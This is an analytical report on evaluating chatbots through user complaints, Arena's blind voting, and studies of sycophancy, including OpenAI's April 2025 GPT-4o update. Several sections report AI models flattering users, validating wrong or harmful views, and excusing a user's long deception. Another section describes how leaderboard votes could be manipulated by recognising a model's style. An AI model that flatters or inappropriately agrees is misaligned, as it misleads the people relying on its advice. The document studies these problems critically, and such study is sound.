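Informal reports are good at revealing that something may be wrong. Claude's users try far more kinds of task than Anthropic can test in advance, and in both cases they noticed problems that its evaluations had missed. Loyalty matters little when anyone can check what a report describes. A devoted user and a critic can both see Thai characters in the middle of an English answer, but they may disagree about whether Claude "feels lazy".

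A sudden rise in complaints is a better reason to look for a fault than a gradual rise. Chen and colleagues found that harsh verdicts increased gradually, whereas negative reports about Claude spiked on 29 August 2025, the day Anthropic made the change that sent many more requests to the wrong servers. A spike still doesn't prove there is a fault, because an impressive demonstration can raise expectations overnight, as GPT-4o's did.

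The same reports are a poor way to compare how often rival products fail. By late 2025, about 46% of posts about OpenAI's models were negative, compared with 27% of those about Anthropic's. This difference is weak evidence that Claude was the better or more honest chatbot, because the two sets of posts came mostly from different communities, whose members used the products for different things and had different reasons to complain. OpenAI's users had recently protested against the loss of GPT-4o, while many of Anthropic's were enthusiastic about a coding tool. Nobody knows how many conversations went well for each complaint, or how many people noticed a fault without posting about it.

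A comparison of honesty would be even less reliable. Users reported garbled text because it spoiled the answer, but they are less likely to report an invented fact they didn't notice or flattery they enjoyed.

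## Anonymous voting on Arena

Chen and colleagues studied rising standards using anonymous votes from Arena, a website previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes. Arena voters normally do not know which models they are judging, so their opinions of a company have much less opportunity to influence them than they would if they were complaining about Claude on Reddit.

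### How a battle works

In each comparison, which Arena calls a battle, a user enters any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026). Arena asks her to "decide which answer best fits your needs" (Arena, *How It Works*). If she can't decide, she can call a tie or send more prompts to the same two models before voting, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the site.

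The site reveals both models' names immediately after the vote. If the user continues the chat, the site picks two new models, so she does not keep judging a pair whose names she has learned. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking.

Users can also choose models by name. In Side by Side mode, they compare two models with the names showing. Arena keeps their votes for research but does not count them in the public ranking. In Direct mode, they chat with one named model and usually have nothing to vote on.

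Direct mode now has an exception, which Arena (2026) calls "Battles in Direct". The site occasionally interrupts a chat with a named model to show an anonymous battle, then returns the user to her chat after she votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that about 10% of direct chats have included these battles since March 2026, and that the votes have counted since May. The site draws both models in the battle at random and hides their names, even though the user began by choosing a model.

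Arena also discards some anonymous votes. It removes votes from conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering (less than 4% of votes). When many people submit the same prompt, it keeps only a limited number of their votes, which removes about 10% of all votes. Since September 2025 it has also excluded people whose voting patterns are so unusual that they seem to be choosing arbitrarily. These filters would not exclude a devoted Claude user who reads both answers and votes for the one she likes.

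### How votes become ratings

A simple count of wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a strength, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

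Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of A and B, and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. If the strengths are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's strength is 1 greater than B's, the probability is about 73%. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes.

Arena converts the strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If A wins a share *p* of its votes against B, A's lead is 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

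In an invented example, models A and B are equally good, and voters with no loyalty choose each half the time. If voters could see the names, the 30% who are loyal to A would choose it 80% of the time. A would then win 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.59, or 59%, of the votes, which would give it a lead of about 63 rating points over B.

If Arena hides the names and nobody recognises A, the loyal voters choose like everyone else and A's lead disappears. If a fifth of them recognise A from its style and favour it as before, these voters make up 6% of all voters. A's share is then 0.06 × 0.80 + 0.94 × 0.50 = 0.518, and its lead is about 12.5 points, so anonymity has removed about four-fifths of the bias.

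| Invented situation | A's share of votes | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Names visible; 30% of voters loyal to A | 59% | 63 points |
| Names visible; 30% loyal to A and 20% equally loyal to B | 53% | 21 points |
| Names hidden; a fifth of A's loyal voters recognise it | 51.8% | 12.5 points |
| Names hidden; nobody recognises either model | 50% | 0 |

In the second row, B's supporters choose A only 20% of the time, which cancels much of A's advantage. Loyalty therefore distorts a ranking most when one product has many more devoted users than its rivals.

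More votes would not remove the remaining 12.5 points. After 1,000 votes between A and B, chance alone would make the lead uncertain by about 22 points either way, so nobody would notice the bias. After 100,000 votes, the uncertainty would be about 2 points, and A would appear reliably better than B even though the two models are equally good.

### Identity leaks

An identity leak is easiest to spot when the answer contains the model's name. If a user asks "What is your name?", one of the models may reply that it is Claude. Chiang and colleagues removed such conversations by searching for the names of models and companies. In July 2025, Arena strengthened its checks by using a language model to identify prompts in which users directly try to extract a model's identity.

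These checks do not catch a familiar style, such as GPT-4o's heavy use of emojis. Unlike the blind GPT-4o voting site, Arena lets models use their normal length and formatting, which makes the test more realistic but the models easier to recognize.

Software can often identify a model from its text. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that software could detect a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy for most of the models tested. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) had software identify which of two answers came from a chosen model, and it was right about 89% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the prompts. Guessing would have been right half the time in both studies.

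Those figures do not measure how often a person would recognise a model. The software was trained for the task, while a voter relies on memory and may not be trying to identify anything. She may also know one chatbot's style well and have no idea what the other model is. Researchers have not established how many of Arena's voters recognise a favourite, so the one-fifth in the example is an assumption. Asking voters to guess the models before the names appear would help measure the true share.

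A company or an activist could manipulate the ranking by recognizing one model's answers and voting for it every time it appeared, however bad the answer was. The 2025 study tested this only in simulations, in cooperation with Arena, which knew of no real attempts at the time. Arena already limited how fast people could vote and tried to detect bots and malicious users. It was also adding logins and more bot checks.

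A fan who recognises her favourite model's style may favour its answer while sincerely believing that she judged fairly. She might ask an ordinary question, think one answer sounds like Claude and read it more generously. Measures against manipulation would probably not detect this, because her voting pattern would look normal. Arena should not discard her vote simply because she recognised the model, since she may have preferred its answer for good reasons.

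### Named and anonymous votes on the same models

Comparing named and anonymous votes on the same models would directly measure how much bias Arena's anonymity removes, but no such comparison appears to have been published.

Arena has votes on named models from Side by Side mode, but comparing them with votes from anonymous battles would not show whether the names influence voters. Side by Side users choose the models, and someone may pick Claude because she has a programming task that she thinks suits it. Claude could then win more often than it does in random battles because the prompts are different, even if its name influences nobody.

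Arena's old method of ranking video models came closer to a proper experiment. According to the changelog, people voted on pairs of videos in a public Discord server, and Arena revealed the models' names after a pair had received two votes. Later voters judged the same two videos with the names visible, and Arena excluded their votes from its ranking for fairness. Comparing early and late votes could have given a rough estimate of the label effect, although the later voters may have differed from the first two, and a preference between videos would reveal little about honesty. Arena has since moved video voting to its website, where only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

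Battles in Direct provide some indirect evidence. In May 2026, Arena reported that a model had an advantage in these battles if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. For example, someone who had been chatting with a Claude model would be more likely to choose another Claude model's answer.

Loyalty could contribute to this advantage if some voters recognised the company's style. But voters may also have chosen their first model because they liked its style, then liked the same style again without recognising it. The second model may also have written a better answer because it could continue more smoothly from a closely related model's text. Arena did not report how large the advantage was. It now estimates the effect as a separate term in the Bradley–Terry calculation so that the advantage does not raise the model's rating.

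### Who votes and what they like

Hiding model names does not make Arena's voters a random sample of people who use chatbots. They include researchers, developers and students as well as everyday users, and LMArena argues that their votes are sincere because they are unpaid volunteers. In data Chiang and colleagues published in 2024, 77% of conversations were in English. If many voters are programmers, a model that is good at code may rank higher than it would among people who want help writing letters.

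People also choose whether to vote. By June 2026, Arena's users had held more than 700 million conversations, several times the number of votes, though many of those conversations gave people nothing to vote on. Anonymity helps keep loyalty from affecting this choice, because a fan who doesn't recognise either model cannot vote only when her favourite has done well. On a forum, she knows which model she is praising or criticising when she decides whether to post.

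Loyalty may affect a user's taste even when the chatbots' names are hidden. After two years with one chatbot, she may have come to like long answers with headings because that is how it writes, and she may have learned to write prompts that suit it. She could therefore vote for it without recognizing it. Her vote is unbiased if bias means the part of a rating that changes with the name, but many votes like hers could give a popular product a higher rating than newcomers would.

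Arena has a partial remedy for the influence of style. In 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group then behind the site, introduced "style control", which takes account of an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Arena does this by adding the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − s × d))

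Here *d* is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and *s* is how strongly voters favour longer answers in general. Suppose A's answers are usually longer, and A beats B in 59% of votes. If longer answers win about as often in battles between other models, the calculation attributes A's lead to length and gives the two models equal ratings.

This correction can go too far, because an answer is sometimes longer for a good reason. A reply that explains a tax rule and gives an example may deserve to beat a one-line reply. Arena also applies the correction after the vote, so voters still see the headings and lists, and a fan can still recognise her favourite model by them. The four features do not include tone, so they would not identify an answer that won by praising the user. In August 2025, Arena made the uncorrected ranking the default for models that search the web, because it had found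 that style affected those votes differently.

### The dispute over private testing

Voters do not know which model they are judging, but the company that supplied it does. Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under code names, receive the results privately and then decide what to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) argued that this practice had distorted the ranking. The paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on Arena.

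Singh and colleagues studied data from about 2 million battles. They identified 27 private models that Meta tested in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories and concluded that Arena had allowed a few favoured companies to test many variants and publish only the best score.

A company can gain from this even if its variants are identical, because every rating contains some random error. Suppose it submits 27 copies of one model, and each rating has a margin of error of 21 points. If the company publishes only the highest rating, that rating will be about 21 points too high on average, even if every voter judged the model fairly.

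To test the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Ratings were so close that even the 12.5-point lead in the loyalty example could have moved a model up several places.

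LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

LMArena's other, stronger reply was that new voters keep judging a model after its release, and their votes gradually correct a score that was high by luck. The company estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. It also objected that a simulated gain of 100 points depended on how much the researchers assumed variants differ. Singh and colleagues report this simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants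 in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Neither figure is a good estimate of the actual gain on Arena.

If a company tests 27 different versions of a model and releases the one voters like best, new voters will probably like it too, provided the versions really differ. LMArena considers this a benefit, because private testing helps companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will instead produce models that suit Arena's voters without being better in general. Both could be true of the same model. A company that chose the most popular version would still have to check separately whether it was more or less honest than the others.

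The two sides also disagreed about access. LMArena said that any company could test private models, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025. It also said the researchers had reported that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, when the correct figure was 40.9%. Most of that gap comes from different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and that models whose developers published only the trained weights received another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

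Another dispute was over whether companies could use Arena data to improve their scores. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. When the share from Arena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that this test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not show how much the model would gain in human votes.

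### The present rules

Arena has since adopted some of the researchers' five recommendations. The table compares the recommendations with Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation from Singh and colleagues | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Companies receive private scores and can withdraw an unreleased model. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it completes the test and publishes the score. |
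| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Companies may test several variants, within limits set by Arena's capacity. The policy gives no number. |
| Retire the same proportion of closed and open models | Arena may retire a model that is unavailable, outdated, or both more expensive and worse than several others. It sets no proportions. |
| Choose models for battles fairly | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments. The rating calculation corrects for unequal numbers of battles. |
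| Disclose which models have been removed | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles. |

Arena also promised in 2025 that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes. Under the current rule, any model that was tested anonymously and then released has a "preliminary" score until it has "enough fresh votes", but the rule does not specify how many.

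A model can now enter the ranking after 1,000 votes, although Arena says it usually collects more. LMArena estimated that choosing the highest-scoring of 50 variants could add 11 points by chance, assuming 3,000 votes. With 1,000 votes, random error is about 1.7 times as large, so the gain could be about 19 points until new votes correct the score. Small leads in preliminary scores therefore warrant caution.

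Other rules prevent a company from earning a rating with one model and releasing another. If a model enters the ranking before its release, the company must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and must do so within two weeks. Arena removes the model if the released version differs. Singh and colleagues had complained that nothing guaranteed that the model on the leaderboard matched the one the public could use.

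### Whether the better answer is more honest

Arena tells voters to choose the answer that best fits their needs, without mentioning honesty. Suppose the woman with the bakery plan enters it on Arena. One answer calls her brave, and the other begins by warning her that four months of savings may not be enough. If she votes for the first because she wants encouragement, she has followed the instruction. Her vote shows which answer she preferred, but not whether she noticed that it was flattering.

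Voters can also miss factual errors. Arena acknowledged in July 2026 that checking claims is slow, so votes may not reflect accuracy. It had AI search agents check more than 2 million claims from real battles. In ordinary text battles, models made about five checkable claims per answer, and 87% of them were true, which leaves roughly two false claims in every three answers.

Models that people preferred were only slightly more likely to be accurate, and Arena calls preference and accuracy "largely orthogonal", meaning nearly unrelated. Most of the models that ranked highest on votes alone lost points as Arena gave more weight to accuracy. Anthropic's models were generally more popular, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more accurate.

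Arena now offers a ranking that weights accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that people have to select it from a menu. In the accuracy part, an answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. A model that admitted it did not know an obscure painter's birth date would therefore win on accuracy against one that invented a date, even if the voter preferred the confident answer.

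Accuracy is still not the same as honesty, and a sycophantic reply to the bakery plan might contain no checkable factual claim. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists another measure from October 2026, the Alignment Index, which covers false attribution and "deceptive completion" by AI agents. These are closer to honesty, but Arena measures them from records of agents' work rather than by asking people which answer they prefer.

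A high rating in Arena's main ranking is good evidence that voters liked a model's answers for reasons other than its name. It is not evidence that the model is honest, because voters are asked to choose the better answer rather than the more honest one.

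## Why sycophancy can win when the model's name is hidden

Flattery is just as pleasant when the model's name is hidden, so a model that flatters more than its rivals could gain votes on Arena even if nobody recognised it.

Flattery may also create loyalty. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 participants, one lasting three weeks, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They found that sycophantic AI immediately gave people emotional support and esteem support (expressions of confidence in a person's worth or abilities). Someone who gets that support every day might become attached to the product, much as Oliver proposed that repeated satisfaction leads customers to like a brand. She might then rate the chatbot just as highly in a blind test, because she would still enjoy its manner. A researcher who found no label effect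 could wrongly conclude that she was a good judge of its honesty.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

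In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to write high-scoring answers more often. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

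Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. It tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used ChatGPT. Both versions were GPT-4o, so users were not choosing between rival brands. They seemed to like the update, and OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy.

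OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, a practice it calls "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update that users liked. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The episode is evidence for informal judgment. Some testers noticed a problem that the users' preferences had not revealed, even though they worked for OpenAI and knew whose model they were testing, so any loyalty would probably have inclined them to approve it. However, the testers were specialists who knew the company's written rules for how its models should behave. Forum users generally lack that knowledge, so the testers' success is weaker evidence that forum posts are reliable.

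The testers also did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI did not report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about most updates, their doubts about this one were a poor warning. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o by then, so even a perfect record would have been weak evidence that the testers' judgment was reliable.

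By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could tell from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Users had seemed to like it in the A/B test, but such a test measures the average reaction, and most people may have enjoyed the new manner. If only 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users disliked it, that would still be five million people. Users also judge one reply at a time when they press a thumb button. Someone may enjoy being called brilliant once and become suspicious a couple of days later, after the model has called all her ideas brilliant.

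OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also considered an "alpha" phase in which users could volunteer to give feedback before a release. Loyalty could easily influence that feedback, because the volunteers would probably include many devoted users who knew they were trying a new version.

### How people rate agreement and criticism

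In experiments, researchers can give people the same problem and vary only whether the reply agrees with them. The final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, describes three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong each time, but participants did not know this. They read a reply that either endorsed the behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some talked to a chatbot that took their side about as readily as leading commercial models do, and others to one that disapproved.

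Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher for quality. After the live chats, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale than the other group rated theirs, and its integrity 0.45 points higher. They were also about a point more convinced that they had been right in the original conflict.

Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although the models were only echoing their views. This is some of the most direct evidence on honesty judgments, but the main article does not report how many participants used these words. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) notes that people found the sycophantic and critical replies equally neutral, and gives an example of flattery that can be hard to spot. A user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years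 that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The reply's careful wording could pass for balance, although it excused a long deception.

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers also varied whether participants were told that an AI or another person had written the reply, although an AI had written all of them. The researchers could therefore estimate the effects of this label and of sycophancy on the same ratings.

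| Rating, in points on a seven-point scale | Effect of a sycophantic reply | Effect of saying that a person wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.90 | +0.64 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.68 | +0.56 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.68 | +1.09 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.96 | +0.67 |

Hiding the supposed author would have removed the effects in the last column but not those in the middle one. Blinding would still be worthwhile, because the label had its largest effect on trust in the adviser's integrity, the rating closest to honesty. But the label identified the adviser as a person or a machine, and a company's name would probably matter less.

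These experiments compared flattery with disapproval, so they do not show that people prefer flattery to balanced advice. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers told the disapproving model to be critical but polite. They did not include a neutral version because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the earlier experiment with opinionated chatbots, participants trusted a balanced chatbot more than one that reinforced their views.

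Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, whereas an Arena voter sees two answers side by side. If one answer raises an obvious objection, the voter may notice that the other omits it. She may also miss the difference, as most of the novice programmers did after using both a sycophantic chatbot and one that corrected them.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes them in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, another with one that questioned them, and a third with one that had no special instructions. A fourth group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment,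 with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

Participants consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to talk to them. They also considered them unbiased and the disagreeing chatbots highly biased. Their judgment of the disagreeing chatbots was reasonable, since the researchers had told those chatbots to challenge whatever the participant believed, but the sycophantic ones were just as one-sided. The participants included similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so a sycophantic chatbot would have supported gun control with some and opposed it with others. Each participant saw only their own conversation, so a chatbot that shared their opinion may have seemed well informed.

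The third experiment, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to separate the effects of two sycophantic behaviors, validating users' opinions and giving them one-sided facts. Some chatbots gave participants facts, while others only validated their opinions or disagreed with them. Validation explained how much people enjoyed the conversation, but it was the one-sided facts that explained how much more extreme and certain their opinions became. A user's enjoyment is therefore a poor guide to how far a chatbot has misled her.

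### Whether voters prefer flattering answers

Outside these experiments, voters compare ordinary answers that differ in many ways. Companies and researchers collect the votes in preference datasets, where each entry contains a prompt, two or more answers, and the voter's choice.

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a test for behaviours that protect a user's self-image, such as reassuring her without criticism, hedging instead of giving direct advice, and accepting a questionable assumption in her question. They applied it to 1,404 advice queries from preference datasets and found that the answers people preferred were more sycophantic than the ones they rejected. According to Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the differences were statistically significant in four datasets but small.

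The result does not show that people were choosing flattery in particular. One reply that Cheng and colleagues class as sycophantic tells someone anxious about an unanswered text that her feelings are understandable. A voter could prefer that reply because it is kind, and it need not mislead anyone.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, tried to separate appropriate agreement from sycophancy. They used an AI model to classify the user's claim as valid or not and to score how far each answer agreed with it, from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched the majority human label for 92% of 299 test answers. They then compared the scores of chosen and rejected answers in three datasets.

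| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers choosing the more helpful answer) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When two Arena answers differed in how agreeable they were, voters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. Suppose a model always gave the more agreeable answer in such cases, had no other advantage, and won half of the remaining battles. It would then win about 54% of battles in which the user makes a claim, a lead of 30 rating points. Such battles were about a quarter of the Arena conversations, if the researchers drew their full sample of 50,000, so the lead across all battles would be about 8 points. That could move a model up a few places where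 the ranking is crowded, but it could not turn a poor model into a leading one.

Even those 8 points may reflect a preference for accuracy rather than flattery, because when a user is right, the accurate answer agrees with her and voters should prefer it. The gap in Arena was 14.2 points among valid factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and that voters often show it where agreement is appropriate.

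This conclusion fits Arena less well than it fits the datasets as a whole. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, a larger gap than for valid factual claims. The gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment people slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. The paper reports only that each figure is based on more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error for the Arena figure would be about 13 points either way, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be zero.

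The differences between datasets may come from the instructions. Arena voters choose the answer they like for their own purposes, whereas Community Alignment was designed to study people's values, which may have led its annotators to think more about what a good answer should do. The people and their prompts also differed, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of these factors caused the differences.

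Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated sycophancy more directly. They had an AI model write two answers to each of 100 questions that expressed an opinion, with the answers differing mainly in how sycophantic they were. People chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time, though with only 100 questions, this result is also compatible with a modest preference for it, up to about 60%. The sycophancy in their published example is blatant, with the answer praising an "insightful question" about the benefits of exercise.

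People may resist obvious flattery but accept a subtler kind. According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, participants could often recognise excessive flattery, but many found a chatbot more authentic when it quietly moved its opinion towards theirs and kept a neutral tone.

### How training can strengthen a weak preference

A small preference for flattery among voters could produce a large change in a model. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would choose, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If flattery raises the score even slightly, this training could lead the chatbot to flatter every time.

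In a common form of this training, the ideal result is:

new odds = old odds × e^(r / k)

Here the odds are the number of flattering answers the chatbot gives for each plain one, and *r* is the difference between the two answers' scores. The developer uses *k* to set how closely the chatbot must keep to its earlier behaviour, and a smaller *k* allows more change.

Suppose voters choose the flattering answer 59% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses for its ratings, converts this to a score difference of ln(0.59 / 0.41), or about 0.36. If a chatbot initially flatters in half its answers, its odds of flattering are 1. If *k* is 1, the odds rise to 1.44 and the chatbot flatters 59% of the time, which matches the voters' preference. If *k* is 0.1, the odds rise to about 38 and the chatbot flatters 97% of the time.

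Real training rarely goes this far, because developers use other reward signals and stop before the chatbot reaches the ideal result. OpenAI's main reward signal had apparently restrained GPT-4o until the company changed the mix of signals.

A chatbot could also learn sycophancy from sensible votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if a dataset contains many valid claims, people may reward agreement for good reasons while the model learns that agreeing with users in general gets a high score. It could then agree with users who are wrong.

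Evidence on how strongly training amplifies such preferences is mixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined five features of answers, including length, jargon and sycophancy. On average, the features correlated at 0.36 with a reward model's choices but at −0.12 with people's choices, so the reward model favoured features that people slightly disliked. For sycophancy, however, reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, so the average describes features such as vagueness and jargon better than it describes flattery.

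Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a related mechanism by training a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from an AI judge. Some of the judge's instructions emphasised a value such as supportiveness or empathy, and matching instructions played it down. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The increase is modest, given that the researchers picked values likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

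Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, investigated when sycophancy appears during training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally on preferences. The study used three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage, and ran three tests on each copy. The factual test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, and the opinion test measured how often it adopted the user's view. The social test used measures from ELEPHANT to assess how often it protected the user's self-image.

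| Sycophancy score before and after preference training | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual test | 53% → 48% | 61% → 64% | 51% → 45% |
| Opinion test | 92% → 92% | 80% → 82% | 85% → 92% |
| Social test | 77% → 74% | 84% → 88% | 75% → 74% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models were already highly sycophantic before it, after learning to imitate example answers. On the social test, scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the end of text prediction and the end of that imitation stage. A model can therefore learn to flatter before any voter has compared its answers. Yang and colleagues argue that developers' choice of training data may contribute more to sycophancy than users' preferences do.

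Preference training had little room to raise some of the scores. SmolLM3, for example, already adopted the user's view 92% of the time. The researchers also did not study a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings from its own users, as OpenAI's was in April 2025. Their results are compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because a model can acquire most of its sycophancy early and still become noticeably more sycophantic when its developer gives users' approval more weight.

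These results make it unlikely that voters are the main source of sycophancy, but voters could still help it persist. A company that chooses between two candidate models by blind vote may release a flattering one that it would have rejected after a direct test for sycophancy. This can happen without any further training, and the April update passed its A/B test in much the same way.

### When a blind vote is informative about sycophancy

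Voters who can't see the models' names can detect sycophancy when they know that agreement would be wrong. A voter who deliberately tells two models that 18 − 12 = 5 can see which one accepts the error, and she will probably vote for the other. If she believes the error, she may vote for the model that agrees with her. The ranking treats both votes the same because it doesn't record whether she knew the claim was false.

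The question that voters answer also makes a large difference. Surge AI's blinded raters slightly preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 overall, but when asked to mark problems, they marked sycophancy in far more of GPT-4o's answers. Their overall preference alone would not have revealed this.

Votes are least informative when users have personal reasons to want agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement preferred agreeable answers more strongly. In Arena, the gap rose from 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 when the stakes were high. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9, perhaps because crowdworkers were only imagining that the requests were theirs. The woman with the bakery plan has more to lose from bad advice than someone asking about a film, but she may also want more strongly to hear that her plan is good.

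A blind vote also cannot reveal sycophancy that appears only when a chatbot has information about its user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same messages with and without a profile of the user. When the profile came directly before the message, the models' rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points. OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Ordinary Arena battles start without a profile, so voters may be judging a less agreeable version of the model than the one its most loyal users talk to.

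## AI judges that see, or do not see, a model's name

Developers often use an AI judge instead of human votes, usually because of cost. Human votes are also slow to collect, and voters may prefer the answer that flatters them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) says that having people review thousands of medical scenarios for several models would be too slow and expensive.

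An AI judge may have brand bias even though it has never paid for a subscription or confided in a chatbot. It learned from text that includes people's opinions of AI companies, so a company's reputation may influence its judgments much as it would a person's. It may also show self-preference, and hiding the models' names would not prevent this if the judge favours its own writing style.

### Blog posts under true and false names

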